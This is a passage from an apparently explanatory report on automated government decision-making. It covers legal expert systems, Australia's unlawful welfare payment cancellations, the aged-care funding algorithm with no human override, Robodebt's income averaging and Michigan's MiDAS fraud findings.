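Keeping track of time also caused trouble. If a claimant wins an appeal in June about a payment in March, he was entitled to it in March, even though the office correctly recorded in April that it had refused him. The program therefore has to record separately what was true on each date and what the office believed on that date.

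### Is there a fixed meaning to translate?

Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, restates an objection he first published against the Imperial College group in 1986. He argues that the group wrongly assumed the law has a core of settled meaning that a programmer can extract. In his view, lawyers work out what a provision means by arguing over particular facts, against an opponent who reads it differently, before a judge whose identity may decide the result.

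Leith's evidence comes mainly from interviews with barristers, who valued knowledge of procedure more than knowledge of the rules. One, who handled licensing cases, said that courts had defined every word of the statute, yet the parties still fought over every tiny point. Leith asks readers to imagine two litigants in front of a judge, each waving a printout in their favour from their own expert system.

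The original paper caused a row that reached *The Guardian*, and the journal that had published it distanced itself. Leith thinks the dispute was heated partly because a British research programme was then spending about £200 million of public money on such technologies. The dispute went on for years, and Bench-Capon (1994) was still answering another critic, Moles, whose position he summed up as "Law is not rules".

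Barristers mostly see disputed cases, so Leith's interviews probably make the law look more unsettled than it is. A rule can safely settle the case of a woman born in London in 1990 to two British parents, because she is clearly a citizen. His objection is stronger when a program makes the decision. In court, each side argues for its reading of the law once the facts are known, but a programmer has to choose a reading before anyone makes a claim. The system then applies that reading to people who may never learn that another was possible.

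### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, Gregory Conti and John Nelson tested whether a law as seemingly clear as a speed limit leaves anything to interpret. Hartzog and Conti presented the experiment at Stanford in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). A sensor recorded the speed of one car over an hour-long commute, and the researchers asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of the speed limits, according to *Strict-ish liability*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog.

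The programmers worked separately, using the same speeds and limits. Some of their programs issued no tickets. At the other extreme, a program issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

Much of the difference came from how the programmers counted offences. If the sensor takes one reading a second and the car stays above the limit for five minutes, that could be one offence or 300. The law never had to specify how to count, because a police officer stops the car once and writes one ticket. Practical Ethics quotes the researchers as saying that a continuous stream of readings gives a level of detail that manual enforcement can't match, and that every programmer had to decide what to do with it.

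The researchers asked one group of programmers to enforce the letter of the law and another its intent, and gave a third a legally reviewed specification. The third group's results varied less. The experiment shows that precise data and a numerical limit aren't enough to determine the result, but it can't show how far two real agencies would diverge, because none of the programmers had legal training and no driver had to pay. A good specification helps a great deal, but if its reviewer has misread the law, every program that follows it will be wrong in the same way.

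Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that some of the inefficiency of human enforcement is worth keeping. People are slower than computers but better at judging context, and their slowness protects the public from perfect enforcement of every law.

### A coding error in Arkansas

A program can also fail to do what its designers intended. In 2016 Arkansas changed how it allotted home care to disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes. Nurses had used their own judgment to set each person's weekly hours. Under the new system they entered the answers to a long assessment, and an algorithm sorted each person into a group with a set number of hours. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

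Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of Ledgerwood and others, and the litigation revealed that the software didn't account properly for cerebral palsy. Nobody had chosen this as an interpretation of the rules, and recognizing the error didn't require a theory of legal meaning. But not every cut in Arkansas was a mistake of this kind, because the new method also reduced some people's hours when it worked as designed. The person receiving care can't tell which kind of cut she got, because she sees only the reduced hours.

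Someone who has both the code and its specification can fairly easily demonstrate an error like this by comparing them. But the comparison is only useful while the specification still matches the law.

### Australia changes "must" to "may"

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises unemployed people who don't meet the conditions of their income support, such as applying for jobs or attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the payments, applies the penalties. People who collect enough demerits enter a "penalty zone", where they lose one week's payment the first time they fail to meet a condition without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment the second time. The third time, Services Australia cancels their payments, and they get nothing for four weeks and have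 to apply again.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025) traces what happened to the cancellation rule. Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act required officials to reduce or cancel a person's payment if the person had persistently failed to meet the conditions and had no reasonable excuse. The software fitted this rule well. An official considered the excuse and, if she rejected it, recorded the failure, and the system then cancelled the payment. "Reasonable excuse" was as vague here as in the British Nationality Act, but an official judged it, and the penalty then followed automatically in law as well as in the software.

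On 8 April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may". An official who rejected a person's excuse now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. The person might, for instance, have missed a morning appointment but come in later the same day.

The software stayed as it was. As soon as an official recorded the failure, the system cancelled the payment. It gave the official no step for considering the second question, and the Ombudsman found that officials did not consider it on their own either. An official judged the excuse, but the penalty followed without a human decision. In 1983, Sergot's team had handled the same kind of discretion by adding a condition that the rule applies only if the person with the discretion decides that it should.

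In its second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman counted 985 unlawful cancellations between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of the people affected but, on average, 16 per cent of those using the government's employment services over nearly the same period. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

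### Who knew, and when

Services Australia had noticed the change of wording a year before it took effect. In April 2021 the department sent the agency a draft of the bill, explaining that "may" would add flexibility and that the department did not want to change policies or processes. Services Australia asked for more detail and said it was "critically important" to meet. After a meeting on 27 April, the department wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that it understood the agency expected no effects on its work. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and the bill went to Parliament on 27 May. The agency later could not give the Commonwealth Ombudsman any record of how it had come to agree.

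The department's policy staff thought the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording would do. The department later told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions", although those decisions had been automatic since 2018.

Routine checks also missed the problem. The department tested the software against its business rules, the written requirements that the programmers work from. Such tests can find coding errors, and this system had several. Two kept people in the penalty zone for too long and affected 1,165 people. The repairs then introduced another error, which the department's regular checks found only after the system had wrongly applied 99 penalties to 73 people. But comparing the software with the business rules could not expose the cancellation fault, because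 those rules were out of date too. Services Australia's quality checks looked for decisions that the legislation didn't support, but the agency assumed that its automatic cancellations were lawful.

Outside lawyers finally raised the issue in September 2023, while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024 without a public announcement, and did not tell the Ombudsman's office until late November. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped as early as September 2023, but thought the March draft gave it enough reason to act. By waiting, the department passed the risk to job seekers.

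The July pause did not cover section 42AM, under which the system cancelled the payments of people who failed to get back in touch within four weeks. Another 45 people lost payments this way before the department paused those cancellations too, on 24 September. The department found that the software had counted the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two days too few to respond. The total affected under section 42AM may be far larger. In its second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman mentions, but does not adopt, a *Guardian* analysis that put illegal cancellations at more than 300,000.

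Some of the 964 people might have lost their payments even if an official had properly considered their circumstances, so the department reviewed the cases one by one. By 1 December 2025 it had made 651 recommendations for immediate compensation, and 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman judged the process unfair, partly because people who wanted to claim more had to find old records to help correct the agency's mistake.

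The department accepted all the recommendations in the August report. By then it had also received a review of the whole computer system from the consultancy Deloitte, which could give no assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

### Language models as rule writers

Language models can summarise a statute and write code, so agencies have a reason to let them draft eligibility rules. Researchers at Georgetown University tested this in 2025 on American food-assistance and Medicaid policies and concluded that people still had to check the results.

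Measuring a model's error rate at turning law into computer rules requires an answer key. The key is simple to write for an income ceiling, where everyone agrees on the right rule. It is much harder to write for the British regulation on full-time work, where the programmers had to decide for themselves that one phrase meant two things. A model that gave the phrase a single meaning might score well or badly depending on who wrote the key.

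Faster drafting also wouldn't have prevented most of the failures described here. Two beginners covered most of the entitlement rules for supplementary benefit in two months, and the hard part was knowing whether they had read the rules correctly. A model may be more useful for comparing old code with an amended statute, and it could well flag a change from "must" to "may". But Services Australia flagged that change in April 2021, and the department answered that its processes would stay the same.

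## How does an advisory system come to decide?

Before the mid-1960s, officials at the Dutch State Student Grants Department used their own judgment to decide who got a grant and how much. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they sometimes rang students to ask how they were doing. They gave girls less than boys on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

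By the late 1980s a computer was making these decisions. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the change in three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, a term from Michael Lipsky's work on public employees, officials deal with people directly and have real freedom in judging each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they fill in fixed electronic forms, and the software determines much of the outcome. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles routine cases from start to finish. The remaining staff design and maintain the software, manage the process, or answer questions and objections.

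### From the official's judgment to the designer's

The grants department's first computers only stored information and printed the officials' decisions. But before a computer can print standard letters, somebody has to sort the possible decisions into categories, and officials then have to assess cases in a way that fits those categories. Once the assessment is standard, the agency knows which facts it needs and can standardise the application form too. The growing number of applicants also made individual attention expensive.

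By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision and an official accepted or rejected it. This is level 5 on the scale of automation, with a human in the loop. Officials were still formally responsible for assessing each application, but according to Bovens and Zouridis they merely pressed a button to accept the computer's decision.

In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in such detail that it left officials nothing to judge. Staff now typed in the students' forms, and the computer decided each application and printed the letter. Nobody looked at the case unless the student objected, as in the office that refused Ana Keller overnight. Parliament chose this deliberately, but officials had lost most of their discretion before the Act. Ten years later the agency began to phase out the typists, because students could enter their own data.

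The Netherlands automated speeding fines much more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning instead of a fine. If the officer wrote a ticket and the driver didn't pay, a prosecutor considered the circumstances and could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. In 1990, a new law moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and set a fixed fine for each offence. Cameras photographed number plates, police staff entered the data, and a central agency's computer sent out the fines. A prosecutor who was convinced that a road sign had been missing could no longer lower the fine.

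In the traffic case, the decision was automated mainly because the law changed. A camera could supply everything the decision needed only once the law set a fixed fine and no longer required somebody to consider why a driver was speeding. In the student grants case, the pressure to automate came from the growing number of applicants and from the automation already in place, since each automated step made it easier to automate the step before it.

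Bovens and Zouridis argue that in both cases discretion passed to the designers, lawyers and computer specialists who turned the law into code. In the student grants system, for example, they had to choose how to calculate travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. Appeals and internal checks had developed over decades to control individual officials, but it was much less clear who should check the designers or whom they answered to.

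The story of the girl and her sewing makes the case for the change easy to understand. A program that has no contact with the student can't penalise him for having a car, and it applies the same formula to everyone. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies, where the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported decision-making. Their own examples come from large, centralised agencies that handle thousands of similar cases under if-then laws, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or ordinary police work will change in the same way.

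### Veterans' claims in Australia

In 1992 the Australian Department of Veterans' Affairs commissioned an expert system called the Compensation Claims Processing System (CCPS). The department paid pensions to veterans for illnesses and injuries caused by their service, but acceptance rates varied widely among its six offices, from 55 to 68 per cent for disability claims and from 42 to 63 per cent for claims concerning a death. Differences in local population or geography couldn't explain the variation.

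Burgess, Cremen and colleagues describe how badly the old arrangement worked in *CCPS*, their 1994 account of the project. A claim passed through at least nine stages, with nobody responsible for the whole. Veterans appealed against more than 30 per cent of decisions, and about 40 per cent of those appeals led to a change, so roughly one decision in eight was changed. Appeals added 80 per cent to the cost of running the programme. Veterans' groups openly advised claimants to hold back information for the appeal, which must have made the first decisions worse.

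The department first tried to fix this with written guidance, producing Statements of Principle for 130 common medical conditions. Each statement lists the ways service could have caused the condition. The one for hepatitis B, for example, covers veterans who had been prisoners of the Japanese or had received an unscreened blood transfusion for a condition their service had caused.

When the department issued these statements on paper and told officials to follow them, the differences between offices grew. Burgess and colleagues attribute this to how the conditions depend on each other. A veteran could receive a pension for pancreatitis if gallstones caused it and service caused the gallstones. The gallstones also counted if they came from cirrhosis of the liver caused by service. To refuse the pancreatitis claim, an official had to rule out the other two conditions as well. Some claims could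 involve more than seven additional conditions. Offices could easily have differed in how far they followed these chains, though Burgess and colleagues don't report how far each one went.

CCPS followed the chains automatically. It worked out which questions mattered, prepared questionnaires for the veteran or the veteran's doctor, and tested the answers against its rules. The officer could accept a claim as soon as the facts supported one ground, but she could not reject it in the program until she had ruled out every possible ground. This difference was deliberate, because the law obliged the department to look for grounds that the veteran hadn't raised. An officer still ran each case, but she could no longer refuse a claim just because she had overlooked a ground.

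Consistency was the strongest reason for building CCPS, but the department also wanted to save money. One stated aim was to reduce "the classification level of the decision-makers", meaning that lower-paid staff would decide claims. One officer would replace as many as nine people, and more than 90 per cent of claims would no longer need advice from the department's doctors. Burgess and colleagues expected staff savings of over A$3 million a year.

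The officer's lower grade matters when somebody later needs to review the system's work. A doctor who reads a hepatitis claim can compare the rule with what she knows about the disease. A junior officer can check whether the answers entered match the documents, but she has little basis for saying that the rule itself is wrong. Her signature therefore confirms only that she ran the program properly, and is not a second medical or legal opinion. Officers who have only assessed claims with the program also don't learn to assess them without it, so after some years the department may have few people who can.

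The department could still review the rules centrally. As medicine and case law changed, its specialists could update the medical knowledge without altering the software. But they could correct a rule only after somebody noticed that it was producing bad results, and the department had deliberately made its front-line staff less qualified to notice.

CCPS also made those staff more capable in some ways. In Queensland, officers began to telephone veterans and complete the investigation during the call. Previously they wouldn't have known which questions to ask. A junior officer with CCPS quite possibly decided claims better than a senior one working from paper. *CCPS* can't establish this, because its authors worked for SoftLaw, the company that built the system, and wrote before every office was using it. They report that the department cut its target time from 180 days to 28, but it had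 never met the old target for most claims. They expected a dramatic fall in appeals but had not yet measured one.

### When a computer's output counts as an official's decision

An agency that wants to remove the officer from decisions altogether has a legal problem. Statutes usually give the power to decide to a minister or the head of a department, whose staff exercise it for them. A program isn't a member of staff, so if a computer issued Keller's refusal and no official had looked at it, she could argue that nobody with the power to refuse her had done so.

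Some legislatures treat a computer program's output as an official decision. Section 2 of the United Kingdom's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make the Secretary of State's decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the department head arrange for computer programs under her control to make decisions, which are then treated as her own.

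This gives claimants some protection, because they can challenge an automated refusal like any other and the agency can't disown it as a computer error. But it also means that no one has to consider the case. An officer can be responsible for a computer's operation without knowing about the individual cases it decides.

How much responsibility the British provision requires is open to argument. An article in the legal magazine Counsel on automation at the Department for Work and Pensions suggests that fully automated decisions with little human oversight may lack the responsibility that section 2 presumes. Part of its argument is that Parliament was authorising something simpler in 1998, before large language models existed. The article cites no judgment that settles the question.

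Nor do such provisions make a bad decision lawful. Australia's automatic payment cancellations were still unlawful once "must" had changed to "may".

Legal permission is most valuable to an agency with a huge number of cases. In March 2025, according to Counsel, a British minister told Parliament that the department's automations had handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours. That is less than five minutes per claim, but doing the same work by hand would take many more staff. The figures don't show how many of these claims a computer decided, since "automation" can mean any technology that replaces human work.

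### Removing the override from aged care

On 1 November 2025, Australia began Support at Home, a programme that pays for the care older people need to keep living at home. An assessor visits or telephones the applicant and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, which can take three hours for someone with complex needs. One algorithm then assigns a funding level and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The assessor can't change the funding level, even if she thinks it is wrong.

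The tool's algorithm combines written rules with a statistical model, although the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls it "rules-based". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom-of-information law, describes three layers. The first covers what the person can do, such as how well she manages everyday tasks, and the second covers how far she already gets the help she needs. Both are spelled out in the legal rules. The third, which the legal rules don't include, adjusts for complications using regression equations with weights estimated from data. An older person therefore could not have worked out her funding level from the legislation alone.

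Early versions let assessors override the result. Researchers tested one in 2022 in a small trial overseen by Flinders University, with actors playing the older people. A national trial the following year collected 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the trial data for the department, thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine anyone's funding. The possibility that a person would still make the final decision was important to the consultants' opinion. They did not examine whether the system worked well enough to decide without a person.

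Officials later told a Senate inquiry that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. The department explained the new limits to the organisations that employ the assessors just before the launch. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, but they were not to change an ongoing funding level, for instance from 3 to 4.

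The override function itself stayed in the software, but an assessor who used it would have to type in a reason. The department planned to monitor how often assessors did this and to raise improper use with their employer as part of managing its contract. At first it promised to be "supportive and educational" about this.

### The department's case

The department gave a legal reason and a policy reason. The legal reason was that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets fixed criteria for each funding level, so an official has no power to approve a different level. This explains why assessors had to accept the result on 1 November, but not why the government wrote the rules that way or why they couldn't have included an exception.

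The policy reason was consistency, as it had been for CCPS. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the Senate inquiry that people with similar needs had received vastly different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Under the old system, assessors put about 20 to 25 per cent of people in the highest of four levels, but as many as 60 per cent in some parts of the country. According to The Medical Republic's report on the hearing, *What are human assessors good for*, he linked this inconsistency to A$4 billion of unspent funds, because some people had been allocated more than they needed.

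An unrestricted override could easily bring these problems back. If assessors in one state had been unusually generous, many would presumably use the override to remain so. But the figures don't show which offices were right, and an algorithm can be consistently wrong. Results can also still vary because assessors enter the answers that the algorithm uses. Two assessors may disagree about whether a man who takes 40 minutes to get dressed can dress himself, and in the roughly 24 per cent of assessments done by telephone, the assessor couldn't watch the person perform such tasks.

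The tool combines up to 11 established tests. Aged Care Insite published expert criticism that each test has its own error rate and that these errors compound. Some errors may instead cancel out, depending on how the algorithm combines the tests. The article's stronger criticism is that no studies have examined how well these combined assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them.

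Department staff prepared an answer for anyone who asked whether assessors could override the algorithm for First Nations people, which was that they could not, but should consider using culturally appropriate tests. The trial gives some reason to worry about that answer, because Taylor Fry found that during the first half assessors made very little use of the tests of memory and thinking, including one designed for Indigenous people. The department had to remind them partway through how important these tests were.

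### "To run the algorithm"

At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked why an official approves the assessment if she can't change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, replied that this official checked that the assessor had filled in the tool properly. "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm", she said, and to confirm that the answers accurately represent the person.

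That is a fair description of a screen-level bureaucracy. The official is legally the decision-maker, but she decides only what to enter into the system. CCPS led to much the same division of work by making officers less expert, whereas the aged-care system kept trained assessors but removed their power to act when they disagreed with it.

Assessors can describe a person's circumstances in free-text fields, and they said during the trials that they valued this, but the algorithm doesn't read those fields. Atkinson told senators that using them in the calculation wasn't practical, but that they help the assessor write a support plan afterwards. So if an assessor learns something important that doesn't fit any of the set questions, it can affect how a person spends her funding but not how much she gets. Keller's loan repayment had much the same problem.

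The department could not say how often the officials who approve assessments had challenged a result. An assessor who thinks the algorithm is wrong can't change the level, but she may be tempted to go back and describe the person as a little frailer. None of the published evidence shows how common this is. If it happens often, the system becomes less consistent even though its records look orderly, and the department has no record of the disagreements that an open override would have shown.

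### Asking for a review

An older person who disagrees with the result has 28 days to ask the department for a review. When officials appeared before the Senate inquiry, the department had received about 800 requests and completed 181 reviews, 24 of which had changed the decision.

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that by early June 2026 there had been 989 requests since the launch, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. The department had finished 606. It had confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while 215 people had withdrawn their requests and 102 requests had no legal standing. These outcomes total 541, leaving 65 of the finished requests unexplained.

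Among the 224 cases where a reviewer either confirmed or changed the decision, 59 per cent ended in a change. This isn't the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review usually have some reason to expect a better result, and many who received a wrong result will have been too ill or too tired to ask. A change may also mean only that the reviewer corrected one of the person's answers. Reviewers presumably have to apply the same criteria, so a review may not help a person whose answers are all accurate but whose funding is plainly too low.

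### The position in late 2026

The government has responded with special routes for difficult cases. In June 2026 it announced priority assessment for people with motor neurone disease, a fatal condition that can progress quickly, after the tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. In July it announced an escalation route that lets assessors refer to the department any result they think is wrong, though neither change lets them set the level themselves.

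The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published an investigation on 26 October. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that the investigation made ten recommendations, including changing the law so that assessors can override the algorithm's mistakes. Anderson concluded that a reasonable person would lack confidence in the system's fairness, and added that the department may still not "understand key components of the legal framework it created".

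Anderson also found that the government had given a misleading impression of how much testing the tool had undergone. The trials and consultations the government cited concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a *Guardian* report. This helps explain why the department could point to 22,002 trial assessments while its critics said nobody had trialled the algorithm.

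The Ombudsman's report called the tool a "black box", though a department official had written a year earlier that it was not one. They seem to have meant different things. Experts with access to the equations could examine them, but the public had no meaningful explanation of how answers became a funding level. The department published some of the calculation rules on 6 October 2026, but Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman wasn't yet sure they were enough for independent scrutiny. He had not tested whether the algorithm's results were clinically sound and recommended that someone independent do so.

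Ministers have promised an independent review, due in the first half of 2027. Ten days before the Ombudsman's report, they also announced a stronger review route for exceptional circumstances. The government expects this route to open in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). By late November, a Senate committee had called for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides, as Yesil (2026) reported in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*.

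An opposition senator, Anne Ruston, has introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors vary the result on clinical grounds, require decision letters to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the lower house.

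Australia is still automating decisions elsewhere despite the dispute. In August 2026 Parliament passed amendments that allow a computer to make some decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people.

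## What happened when computers raised debts and refused benefits?

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government demanded at least A$1.763 billion in welfare repayments from about 433,000 people under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for these demands. The figures come from the Federal Court of Australia's class action judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated how the scheme worked and why it lasted more than four years. A law blog's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints long extracts from the inquiry's report.

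### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services (now Services Australia), and employers told the tax office what they had paid them. The department had compared the two sets of figures for years. It found hundreds of thousands of discrepancies, and each year it picked about 20,000 files that seemed most likely to involve a large overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and asked the recipient if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay information. The department might then raise a debt.

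A discrepancy was therefore a rough guide to which files to check. Under Robodebt, a discrepancy became enough to establish a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

The government expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. It planned 866,857 reviews covering just three past financial years. Officers would have needed about 43 years to do that many at the old rate of 20,000 a year, so the savings depended on doing the reviews without them.

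In the new process, a computer compared the employer's figure with the recipient's, and the department wrote to the recipient asking her to go online and explain any difference. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the computer averaged her income by dividing the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period under review. If the average was too high for the benefit she had received in a given fortnight, the computer recorded an overpayment. The department then recovered the money from her current benefit or her tax refund, or used debt collectors.

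### A debt created by averaging

Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$1,500 a fortnight from July to December, the first 13 fortnights of Australia's financial year. Then her job ends, and she spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly reporting no earnings. Assume, for illustration, that she can earn A$150 a fortnight before her benefit is reduced (the free area) and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that (the taper).

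Her employer reports A$19,500 for the year. The computer divides this by 26 fortnights and gets A$750 a fortnight, which is A$600 above the free area. It then calculates that she should have received A$300 less in benefits each fortnight.

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,500 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$750 | A$750 |
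| On benefit? | No | Yes |
| Correct reduction in benefit | None | A$0 |
| Reduction based on the average | None | A$300 |

Over her 13 fortnights on benefit, the system calculates a debt of 13 × A$300 = A$3,900, although she owes nothing. A 10 per cent penalty would add another A$390.

The arithmetic is right, but averaging has moved half of her wages into months when she had no job. If the employer had reported the job's dates, the computer could have spread her pay over July to December only, and there would have been no debt. But employers only had to report which financial year the pay was for, and the system often averaged it over the full year.

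The Social Security Act based entitlement on actual fortnightly income so that people would get help when they needed it. The department had used averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their real income. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight.

Such people were rare among those affected. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* describes how Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed departmental data for the Royal Commission and found that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable earnings. He pointed out in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A student might live on benefit until her course ends in November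 and start a full-time job in January. Both fall in the same tax year, so averaging would treat part of her new salary as income from her last months as a student.

Some of the people with unlawful debts may still have owed money. Some recipients had under-reported their earnings, and nobody knows how many of the 433,000 would have owed something if the department had obtained their payslips. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia declared a debt decision invalid if the department had assumed that a person earned more than she reported and its only evidence was an average calculated from tax data. The declaration did not rule out averaging where there was evidence that a person's pay had been constant.

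### When nobody replied

The department had good reason to expect that many people wouldn't defend themselves. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of the people it wrote to made contact. Some of the debts were about five years old, so letters went to addresses people had left and online accounts they no longer checked.

The department also left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and told its officers to direct them back to the website. To disprove the averaged figure, the warehouse worker might need payslips from a job that had ended years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients didn't want to approach a former boss they had got on badly with, or to reveal that they had been on welfare.

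Replying could also lead to a debt. The first letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and their total earnings, and many did so because the total for the year was correct. Nobody warned them that the computer would then average it. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* reports that by 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debts.

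This resembles level 6 on the scale of automation, except that the veto belonged to the recipient instead of a trained operator, and she often didn't know she had it.

By law, the 10 per cent penalty applied only if the recipient had failed to report a change in her income. The department's lawyers seem to have assumed that anyone with a debt calculated from average income had failed to do so. The average was therefore the only evidence for both the debt and the failure to report.

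### What the computer added

The averaging rule could do harm even without a computer. Services Australia lists four versions of the scheme, starting in 2015 with a manual one, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax office's figures to raise a debt when a person didn't respond. A clerk who followed the rule would have charged the warehouse worker the same A$3,900.

Automation let the department apply the rule to far more people. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week. Its officers had previously reviewed that many files in a year. Automation also removed the officer's telephone call, which would probably have revealed within minutes that the worker's job had ended in December. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the Royal Commission called the removal of human intervention "a key factor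 in the harm it did".

The software had ordinary faults too. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names. Nobody had tested the screens with the people who would have to use them. Correcting these faults would have made the system more pleasant to use, but it would still have averaged people's income. The website worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to deal with enquiries, and the scheme never achieved the promised savings.

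### Why it took four years to stop

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the new approach wouldn't change how the government assessed income.

By January 2017 newspapers were full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, and there were reports of a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded that the system's business rules accurately reflected the legislation. Ministers cited his report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The Ombudsman had obtained the 2014 legal advice, but was falsely told that the department had since changed the process to deal with the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption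 Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that a senior official had intentionally misled him.

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because its members ruled that an average couldn't prove what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases, sometimes by obtaining other evidence, but kept averaging everyone else's income. Because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, other recipients couldn't easily learn that somebody with the same problem had won.

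In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful. Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it. The government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, reached much the same conclusion in September 2019, and on 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based only on averaging. It later agreed to refund the money it had recovered, about A$751 million from some 381,000 people.

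Repayment couldn't undo all the harm. Many people had gone through months of fear or hardship, and the Federal Court judge noted in 2026 that many documented cases of deaths were connected to a Robodebt. Even people who proved they owed nothing had spent time finding old records and arguing with the department.

### Automatic findings of fraud in Michigan

While Robodebt mainly issued claims that people owed money, a computer system in Michigan issued accusations of fraud against unemployed people. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) did this without an official's decision from October 2013 until August 2015, when the state's unemployment agency stopped the practice. The news site Bridge Michigan reported that the system was designed to operate without human oversight.

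Claimants who later sued the agency and its contractors described how a discrepancy became a finding of fraud. If an employer's records conflicted with what a claimant had reported, MiDAS sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account that she had stopped checking once her benefits ended. One question was whether she had intentionally given false information. If she didn't reply within ten days, or if her answers failed the program's tests, MiDAS found that she had committed fraud.

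MiDAS also averaged wages. Employers reported them by the quarter, and the system spread them evenly over the quarter's weeks. If somebody worked for the first six weeks, lost her job and then claimed benefits, the system could treat her as having earned wages while she claimed to be unemployed.

An employer's records can show that a claimant was overpaid, but fraud also requires intent. A claimant who misunderstands a form may receive the same overpayment as one who lies. An investigator could talk to the claimant to try to find out which had happened, whereas MiDAS inferred intent from a few preset answers or from the lack of a reply.

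Because of this inference, a claimant could owe a penalty of four times the overpayment, on top of repaying the overpayment itself. A person who had supposedly received $2,000 too much could therefore owe $10,000 before interest.

### How often was MiDAS wrong?

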